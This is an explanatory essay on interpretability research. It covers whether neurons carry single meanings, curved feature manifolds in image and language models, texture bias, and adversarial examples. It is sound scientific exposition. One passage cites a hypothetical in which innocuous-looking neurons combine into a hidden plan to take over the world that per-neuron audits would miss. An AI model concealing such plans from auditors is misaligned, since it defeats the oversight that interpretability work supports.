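In the Qwen3-32B audit, about 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2 to 4%. Hindustan Times reports the new figure for GPT-2 XL, which is the closest comparison because the model is the same. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on 70% is about 4 percentage points either way. The increase from 1.7% therefore comes from better tools and an easier criterion, but the two figures aren't enough to separate their effects. thezvi also warns that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable.

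The unit changed too. In Qwen3-32B and many other recent language models, an MLP neuron multiplies two numbers,

$$a=\text{SiLU}(g)\,u,\qquad \text{SiLU}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}},$$

where $g$, the *gate*, and $u$ are different weighted sums of the token's vector. With $g=3$ and $u=2$, the activation is 5.7. With $g=3$ and $u=-2$ it is −5.7. If $g$ is −3 the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is only −0.3 for $u=2$. The neuron can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two sides are its *poles*. GPT-2's neurons have in effect only a positive side, because their activation function returns almost no negative values.

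Counting poles rather than whole neurons makes the newer model look cleaner. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even these neurons have two jobs unless the poles are related or one of them is rarely active.

Cammarata gives the percentages little weight. In a footnote he says they depend on how weak activations are treated, the layer and what a person counts as one thing, and that he kept a figure in the essay because early reviewers missed having one. His tool also made some neurons look more mixed than they were. For example, it used only the preceding text, so it counted some activations of a *Titanic* neuron as unrelated even though the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

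### What neurons do inside a circuit

If people disagree about whether two inputs are related, they can look instead at how the neuron affects the rest of the model. Cammarata came to think of neurons less as nouns and more as gates that control what passes through a region of the network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper he had promised, followed on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. The team also works at Goodfire, and Cammarata is a co-author.

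Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused an activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped each neuron's activations into *modes* with similar connections on both sides. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some had several. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Both "Colorado" and "tornado" end in "ado", so a lenient judge could count them as one spelling pattern rather than two unrelated concepts. Grouping by connections is less subjective because it depends on whether the rest of the model processes the two cases differently. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

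The team then tested descriptions written by AI agents. A judge model given only a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because almost any description that mentions Colorado separates articles about Colorado from random text. Separating them from articles about Utah would be harder. In a second test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could have repaired.

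In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The result resembles feature visualization, which had never worked well for text because tokens are discrete. It also shows that the descriptions can be used to predict how neurons respond to text that wasn't used to write them. The descriptions could still be incomplete, because a neuron that responds to two kinds of text could reach a record activation with either one.

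*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. For a neuron with activation $a$, this is $a\,w$, where $w$ is a fixed column of the layer's second weight matrix. The input determines how much of $w$ the neuron adds or subtracts, but doesn't change $w$ itself. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and the automated description of when it fires doesn't mention "John", but its output has the same effect in both prompts.

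A single vector can combine two concepts, just as the vector (1, 1) combines the two axes of a plane. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts together in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons across a model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented related concepts, so a distributed fact may still be readable from its parts. The work supports Cammarata's view when applied to neurons' outputs, although the case with "John" would count against him under the older definition, which compares the inputs that make a neuron fire.

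Other evidence that neurons are useful units predates the essay. Arora and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for describing computations in language models, so explaining a computation in terms of neurons need not involve far more parts. Bau and colleagues' rotation test had already shown that neurons in an image network match human concepts better than random directions do.

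Other methods from 2026 start from the opposite assumption. *NeuronScope* splits a neuron's activations into several distinct meanings, and *ROTATE* splits its weights into several directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used an SAE to divide neuron 359 into features for curves at two different orientations. These results contradict the idea that every neuron has exactly one meaning, but Cammarata doesn't claim this. They are weaker evidence for arbitrary packing because the meanings may be related. For example, curves at different angles are similar enough that a neuron could have generalized from one to the other.

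### Objections and replies

People outside interpretability research, including several at OpenAI, were enthusiastic about the essay, but many researchers in the field were less so. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. His figure may be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a short label for a neuron explains little of what the model computes with it.

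Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata admits that the threshold is a choice but replies that the reason things share a neuron matters more. This only partly answers the objection, because deciding that "iy" and "do it yourself" belong together also takes judgement. Tigges and colleagues' modes are a better answer because they depend on measured connections, though someone still has to decide how different two sets of connections must be to count as separate modes.

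Another objection concerns weak activations, which are far more numerous than strong ones. In image networks, people's predictions became much worse when the test photographs were only slightly less extreme, and something similar could happen with text. Cammarata replies that weak activations mostly add related things. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. In the samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judged by their strong activations, but he says these samples were small.

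Tigges and colleagues tested how much the weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% to zero on each pass through the model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that lowers the geometric average of the probabilities it gives the correct tokens by about 6%. So most of the model's ordinary performance doesn't depend on weak activations. But an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on rare behaviours, which are often the ones safety researchers care about most. Weak activations are also a likely place for superposition, if it occurs in these models, because many small contributions can add up to a signal along a direction that no single neuron represents.

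Nanda's other worry is that nobody can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives his deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with a neuron for socks, takes part in a plan to take over the world. Each neuron could have an accurate label, and neither label would mention the plan. The arithmetic is simple. If $p$ and $s$ are the activations of the two neurons, a later neuron could compute

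$$\text{ReLU}(p+s-1),$$

which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 when only one of them is active. Someone who had described every neuron might notice the later one, but an audit of 500 neurons would probably miss it.

Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and that some readers have taken his claims too far. He expects the problem to shrink as researchers label more of a network, because each new explanation of a neuron has to fit the neurons connected to it. He also suggests that this may be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels that idea highly speculative.

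Some evidence suggests that partial descriptions of neurons are useful. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions, top passages and effects on the output detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steered a model about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that finetuning had added to a model. These results are practical reasons to study neurons, but a detector can work well even if the description of its neuron is incomplete.

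### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Finding more neurons with a plausible common theme would not settle the matter, because a determined observer can also find themes in arbitrary mixtures. When Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the top sentences for random directions in BERT, the annotators saw patterns about as often as they did for its neurons. A fairer audit would include artificial neurons, each made by adding the activations of two unrelated real ones, without telling the judges which were which. The audit would be informative if the judges found "one main job" in 90% of the real neurons and 10% of the artificial ones, but not if they found it in 80% of the artificial ones.

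Training the same network several times would test the reason for a pairing more directly. If a layer of 832 neurons stored 1,664 features in random pairs, the chance that cat faces would share a neuron with car fronts would be 1 in 1,663. Superposition favours pairing features that rarely occur together, so the pairs wouldn't be completely random, but cat faces would still have many suitable partners. If cats and cars share a neuron because both are V-shaped, they should be paired much more often, and the same neurons should also respond to flames and pool tables.

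Researchers could also interfere with how a neuron grows. The neuron for "iy" supposedly reached "do it yourself" through "diy". If they removed every "diy" from the training text, neurons for "iy" should rarely come to respond to "do it yourself", unless another word connects the two. Superposition packs phrases together arbitrarily, without needing a connecting word, so if it is the explanation, the removal should make little difference to how often unrelated phrases share a neuron.

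Researchers could test the disputed car circuit on the original InceptionV1 by subtracting the car signal from the dog neurons, leaving the rest of their activity alone, and measuring whether later layers still recognize cars. If Cammarata is right that nothing uses the combination, car recognition should hardly change. A large drop specific to cars would mean that later layers do use information spread over dog neurons. That alone wouldn't prove arbitrary packing, because the neurons might be passing on a pose that cars and dogs share. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to check whether the later layers also lose the car's pose, or only the fact that it is a car.

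## Curved representations in image and language models

A property that varies continuously, such as the angle of a curve, doesn't divide naturally into a particular number of features. This problem is different from the dispute over 4e:55, which is about whether unrelated features share a neuron. As a curve in the image rotates, the activity passes from one of InceptionV1's ten curve neurons to the next, and after a full turn all ten activations return to their starting values. Together they trace a closed loop in activation space, and the position on the loop gives the curve's orientation. Researchers call such a curve or surface a *feature manifold*. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit that the word is partly a hope, since nobody knows whether real activations meet the mathematical definition.

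### One property, many directions

Suppose the loop is a perfect circle, so that the network represents the orientation $t$ as the point $(\cos t,\sin t)$, and a dictionary may use only one of $n$ evenly spaced directions for each point. The nearest direction is never more than $180/n$ degrees away, so with the best scaling the largest error is

$$\sin\left(\frac{180^\circ}{n}\right).$$

This is 0.38 for 8 directions and 0.09 for 36. Getting it below 0.01 takes 315. Yet two axes at right angles reproduce every point exactly if their coefficients can be negative. (An SAE with ReLU needs four directions, because its activations can't be negative.)

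The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing orientation with only two axes. At 45 degrees, the two axes have activations of about 0.71 each, for a total of about 1.41, while a direction reserved for 45 degrees needs an activation of only 1. An SAE with spare latents can therefore lower its penalty by learning one for each small range of angles. The single property "orientation" then appears as dozens of features, each with a sensible label.

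Bhalla and colleagues call this *tiling*. They found that real SAEs mix tiling with the compact solution, so many redundant latents are active at once. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example from a language model, where a curve orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE spread this curve over more than 20 latents. The latents' automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor" and terms for statistical correlation, but none mentioned rhyme.

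Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different directions, since one curve can be tiled in many ways. This explains little for a simple circle. If two SAEs each tile it with eight evenly spaced directions, every direction in one is within 22.5 degrees of a direction in the other. That is a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, which would count as a match in the usual comparisons. On surfaces with more dimensions, the learned directions can differ more.

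### Concepts and geometry in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, started from the usual assumption that activations are sums of a few nearly perpendicular directions, then looked for places where that assumption failed. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,000 directions on DINOv2's token vectors, which have 768 numbers each. Using eight directions per token, the SAE explained over 88% of the variance.

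The researchers first asked which concepts different tasks rely on. If a token is approximately $\sum_j z_jd_j$ and a linear classifier has weights $w$, the score is $\sum_j z_j(d_j\cdot w)$. A concept's average contribution is therefore its average activation multiplied by $d_j\cdot w$. Classification used the widest range of concepts, including an odd type they call "Elsewhere". For rabbits, such a concept is active on the patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit, and it becomes inactive when the rabbit is removed from the picture. A heat map of it would suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

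The 50 concepts most important for dividing an image into objects all followed outlines. To study depth estimation, which DINOv2 had never been trained to do, the researchers altered images to remove some cues and keep others, for example by blurring away shadows. The concepts used for depth fell into groups that depended on perspective lines, soft shadows, or changes between fine and coarse texture.

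Several findings fit poorly with a sparse set of nearly perpendicular directions. Three concepts were active across the whole data set and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The learned directions overlapped more than random ones would, especially for concepts that served the same task. Some pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, pointed in almost exactly opposite directions.

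Some of this evidence is compatible with the linear picture. If the network has one axis from black to white, an SAE has to learn a pair of opposite directions, because each latent can represent only one side. The researchers note that the overlap may also come from the SAE, because its training favors directions where activations vary most.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the SAE is more convincing. Within a single image, the patch vectors lie close to a space of few dimensions and change smoothly across an object. Position could explain some of this, since neighbouring patches have similar coordinates, but the smooth structure remained when the researchers removed the position components. A linear classifier could recover a patch's exact place in the grid up to layer 8, after which its accuracy collapsed. By the last layers, the position information had shrunk to a two-dimensional sheet,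 more like a pair of coordinates than 256 separate labels.

### Sums of mixtures

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that a token is a sum of mixtures. A token might be mostly rabbit among animals, mostly brown among colours and mostly fluffy among textures. Each mixture combines examples that the researchers call archetypes. The mixture is *convex*, meaning its weights are positive and add up to 1, so it lies between its archetypes.

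Attention gives a reason to expect this. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, with softmax weights that are positive and sum to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. For example, suppose one head mixes (0, 0) and (2, 0) while another mixes (0, 0) and (0, 1). With weights of 0.25 and 0.75 in the first head and equal weights in the second, the sum is (1.5, 0) + (0, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5). As the weights vary, each head's output moves along a line segment, and the possible sums fill a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high. This rectangle is the *Minkowski sum* of the two segments, and Fel and colleagues call their proposal the Minkowski representation hypothesis.

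The same rectangle could come from a single head that mixes its four corners, so it's impossible to tell from one layer's activations which mixtures produced them. The researchers prove this in general and recommend using the attention weights and earlier layers as well. Value vectors also depend on the image. The argument from attention, which would hold even for an untrained network, shows that outputs are mixtures of something, but not that the same archetypes recur across images.

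In one test, ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens with less error than the SAE. That is impressive for such a restricted method, but it had the advantage of choosing archetypes separately for each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. In another test, straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. However, paths made of real tokens would stay close to that region for almost any curved shape. Fel and colleagues call these results compatible evidence rather than proof.

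### Colour and position as surfaces

Hue is an obvious candidate for a circular representation because it runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. *The World Inside Neural Networks* cites three studies in which image models represent colours on smooth surfaces organized by hue, saturation and lightness. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where colour words lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When they gradually moved activations from one colour to another, the model's predicted names for numerical colour codes also changed gradually.

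Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next frame of a simulated car in a valley. The vectors for the car's positions formed a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted frame, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images, and sometimes the car jumped to a third place. A straight line can fail because it leaves the curve. On a circle that represents angles, for example, the midpoint between the opposite points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is (0, 0), which doesn't represent any angle.

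### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for curved representations in language models. To avoid counting two separate one-dimensional features plotted in the same plane, they defined a feature as *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other. For example, if $\cos t$ is 1, $\sin t$ must be 0.

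To find candidates, the researchers grouped SAE directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. They couldn't interpret most of the other groups, and don't know whether that is because few such features exist or because their method misses them.

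The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it also has the circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer, so the plane's two dimensions were nearly enough to specify the day in the question.

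According to later work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, Llama reasons about days and months with ordinary base-10 addition. Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* describes the mechanism as a general addition module that works on circular representations of numbers.

Finding the seven days of the week arranged in a circle also doesn't show that the representation is continuous. But Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if positions between the days represented times of day. Goodfire researchers later steered a model along a curve fitted through the seven days and saw its predictions change smoothly.

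Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), who are not at Goodfire, tested both results in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B near its output, in layer 28, the output changed fairly smoothly, as Goodfire had reported. When they steered in layer 2, so that most of the network still had to process the altered activation, the output hardly changed near each day and switched quickly between days.

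The researchers found little sign that the arcs encode time of day. In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", the hour moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Expressing doubt between two days mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle, without filling the gap between the days.

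Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states for the days of the week, arranged in a circle. This undermines the idea that every point on a fitted curve means something. It is still consistent with the interventions on the day circle, which needed only seven points, and seven points on a circle still take up two dimensions. Days are also a hard case for continuity, since no day falls between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues left colour, which is continuous, for later work.

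### Counting characters in a line

Position in a line of text has many more possible values than the day of the week. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, infer the limit from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word still fits. It receives tokens, not characters, so it can't read the line's length directly from its input.

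Ten sparse dictionary features tracked the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Gurnee and colleagues compared these features to curve detectors. They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions held 95% of the variance between these averages. In those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, partly like a helix.

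The representation is curved, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. In the same way, height predicts how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase. The bends help to keep similar counts apart. If 150 counts were evenly spaced on one circle, neighbours would be 2.4 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. If the network adds a second circle of equal size, on which the point moves ten times as fast, the combined similarity of neighbours falls to 0.96, and that of counts 7 apart falls to about zero. The similarity rises again to 0.90 for counts 15 apart, because the point has completed a full turn of the second circle. Gurnee and colleagues found a weaker version of this rise in the model and showed that it follows from fitting many distinguishable values into a few dimensions.

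Removing the six dimensions hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other character counts. Changing only those six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

The geometry also explains how the model notices that the end of the line is near. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset. On a simple circle, let a count $c$ have the angle $c\theta$ and a width $w$ the angle $w\theta$. If a head turns the count by $5\theta$, the dot product is

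$$\cos\bigl((w-c-5)\theta\bigr),$$

which is largest when exactly five characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. One could describe the same computation with the ten features and the connections between them, but it would take many more parts. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the line-wrapping task to openly available models and found that size alone did not determine how well they predict line breaks.

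### Searching for subspaces

In these cases researchers either knew which property to look for or had to regroup directions afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues propose a better way to regroup them, based on which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Latents that tile a curve often exclude each other because each input falls at only one place on the curve, so a search only for latents that are active together would miss them.

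Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the grouping into the dictionary. Their *block-sparse featurizer* divides its latents into blocks and limits how many blocks are active instead of how many latents. It reconstructs an activation as

$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S}z_gD_g,$$

where $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ contains their coefficients, and $S$ is the set of blocks with the largest lengths $\|z_g\|$. If three blocks have the coefficients (3, 4), (1, −2) and (0, 1), their lengths are 5, 2.2 and 1. With room for one block, the program keeps both numbers of the first, whereas an SAE with room for one latent would keep only the 4. Coefficients can be negative, so one block of two directions covers the whole orientation circle without error.

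On artificial data made by adding together points from known circles, spheres and other shapes, single blocks recovered 93 to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an SAE. This was close to a best case, since the data had exactly the structure the method assumes. In DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, blocks also gave a shorter description of the activations than single directions did, counting both the code and the remaining error. The surfaces recovered by the blocks included ones for lighting and shadows.

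Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most of the 32,000 concepts in DINOv3 effectively used two to four dimensions, even when a block had 16 available. This isn't quite a count of curved concepts. One block for arches responds at one end to the foot of an arch and at the other to its top, but a critic could call these two separate features that often occur in the same picture. A critic could say the same about a block for a rabbit's face, which has separate regions for the eyes and the nose.

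The result for InceptionV1 is easier to check, because orientation is known to be continuous. A single block contained the whole range of curve orientations, and both the curve neurons and the SAE features covered parts of it. The block also contained faster-turning components like the second circle in the counting example. One of them repeats every 180 degrees, since $\cos 2t$ has the same value at $t$ and $t+180^\circ$. This explains why some neurons that Olah and colleagues described in 2020 respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. Cammarata, a co-author of *Structuring Sparsity*, later claimed that neurons are readable. The finding is compatible with that claim, because each of the ten curve neurons has a clear label, although no single label reveals the circle of orientations.

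### What would count against the linear view

Most of these findings are compatible with the view that features are directions. Engels and colleagues distinguish two claims in that linear view: that every feature lies along a single line, and that an activation is the sum of a few features. The circles contradict only the first claim. The circle for days lies in a plane, and the model adds that plane's contribution to the rest of the activation as it would any other feature. In a footnote, Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this broader sense. Bhalla and colleagues treat a single direction as the simplest kind of manifold.

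Good reconstruction doesn't show whether a representation is a curve or a set of directions, because enough directions can approximate any curve. Intervening between known values is more informative. A researcher could fit a surface to a model's activations for red, yellow, green and blue, leaving out orange, and check whether activations for real mentions of orange fall on the predicted arc. Steering an early layer to the point for orange should then make the model behave as if it had read "orange", and points on either side should give redder or yellower answers. If the output instead jumped from red to yellow, as it did between days, separate states would describe the representation better.

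If changing the size of a feature's contribution changed its meaning and not just its strength, that would count against the broader linear view. Researchers at Conjecture reported something like this when they rescaled a layer of InceptionV1. The Minkowski hypothesis, unlike the simple picture of directions, also predicts that pushing an activation towards an archetype should strengthen the concept only until the activation reaches the archetype, and that pushing further should weaken it. Steering often does fail when the push is too strong, but that could happen with any representation once the activation is far from any that occurred in training. A fairer test would be to use the location of each concept's archetype to predict the best steering strength beforehand, then check whether the effect peaks at that strength.

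## Texture, invisible patterns and other features people do not use

People can name properties such as hue, orientation and the length of a line, even when a network arranges them in unexpected shapes. A network may also use properties that people ignore or can't see. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline, fur and colours nearly always occur together, along with fine patterns of pixels that nobody notices. High accuracy therefore doesn't show which of these a network relies on.

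### Cat outlines with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to repaint one picture with the texture of another. For example, a cat kept its outline but had an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories, using only pictures that all four of their test networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

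Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, 31.2% for InceptionV1 and 42.9% for AlexNet. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks, and these percentages leave out answers that matched neither shape nor texture. A network that gave 11 shape answers, 39 texture answers and 50 others would also have a shape share of 22%.

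One possible reason is that networks can do well on ImageNet without using shapes. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. After training on these images, the small-patch network reached only 10.0% on images of the same kind, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. ResNet-50's share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%, so its preference for texture had come from the training data, not the architecture. The retrained ResNet-50 was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, such as those with added noise or changed contrast, but not on blurred ones.

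Later models are closer to people on this measure. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that its model matched the human balance of shape and texture better than any before it. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The models leaned towards shape when the question was neutral, but a question about texture shifted their answers towards texture with little effect on accuracy. These models thus represent both properties, and the wording of the question affects which one determines the answer.

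### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape fills only part of it. Style transfer also copies colours and pieces of outline from the picture that supplies the texture. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

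In their own test, which contains no conflicts, they weakened one property at a time in 800 photographs. To disturb shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the outlines of parts. To weaken texture, they smoothed surfaces but kept edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered photographs. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that they kept.

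| | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. The vision transformer did about as well as the better-trained ResNet-50, so architecture alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

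The two tests measure different things, so the same network can look texture-biased in one and not in the other. Suppose a network gives a category 1 point for a matching shape and 1.5 points for a matching texture. A cat without its texture still scores 1 as a cat and 0 as anything else, so the network classifies it correctly. A cat outline with elephant skin scores 1 as a cat and 1.5 as an elephant, so the network classifies it as an elephant. This imagined network would also recognize a cat from texture alone, but the basic ResNet-50 mostly failed when shuffling left little besides texture. The claim that ResNet-50 needs only texture is therefore hard to defend, although shuffling also creates false edges that may confuse a network. Smoothing is also imperfect, because it left about half of the texture by Burgert and colleagues' own measures.

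### How tiny changes add up

People can at least see texture. Networks also respond to patterns too faint for anyone to notice, and *adversarial examples* exploit this. They are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The basic effect already occurs in a linear classifier, whose score is $\sum_i w_ix_i$. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most $e$. The best strategy is to raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, which changes the score by

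$$\sum_i w_i\,e\,\text{sign}(w_i)=e\sum_i|w_i|.$$

With the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and $e=0.1$, the score rises by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight is 0.01 in size and the attacker changes each input by 1/255 of the brightness range, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically moving the score by about 0.015.

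For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights and takes many small steps, as in feature visualization, while keeping the total change within the limit. This explains how invisible changes can have a large effect, but not why the network has weights that respond to them. Those weights could be an accident of training, or they could help the network classify real photographs.

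### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such patterns do help. For two categories with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y f(x)\bigr]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Bigr]>0.$$

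Suppose two features both have the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an invisible change to the image can shift the first by at most 0.2 but the second by 3. The first remains good evidence after such a change, but an attacker can turn the second from evidence for "cat" into evidence for "dog". The second feature is useful but *non-robust*, and ordinary training rewards it as much as the first.

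To test whether real photographs contain non-robust features, the researchers built a training set from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole set, so the labels looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

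In one version, the researchers picked each new label at random, and the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for an ordinary network and 10% for guessing. In the other version, the new label depended on the old category, so that, for example, every dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned what dogs look like from these images would call real dogs cats. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the invisible changes. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with labels that depended on the old category.

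The researchers also did the reverse, starting with a network trained to resist attacks. It had gone through *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from altered images with the correct labels. They then made pictures that kept only the features this network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on those pictures resisted attacks fairly well, so vulnerability depends partly on what the data contain.

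This would also explain why a change designed for one network often fools another. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will probably pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the set with fixed relabelling, then trained five architectures on it. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the set.

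### Replies and replications

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments with the original team's answers. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each reproduced the result of the relabelling experiment.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) checked whether the changes had also added faint traces of visible features. With random labels, such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. He found no sign of this with fixed relabelling, where visible features point to the wrong answer. In a second comment, he showed that a feature can be non-robust just because something useless is mixed into a robust one.

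Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the correct answer. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting every label to the next category. A network does well on the correct labels if it learns from the invisible changes, and on the shifted labels if it learns from the visible content.

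| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the targeted network | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| After relabelling: accuracy on correct labels | 23.7 | 2.5 |
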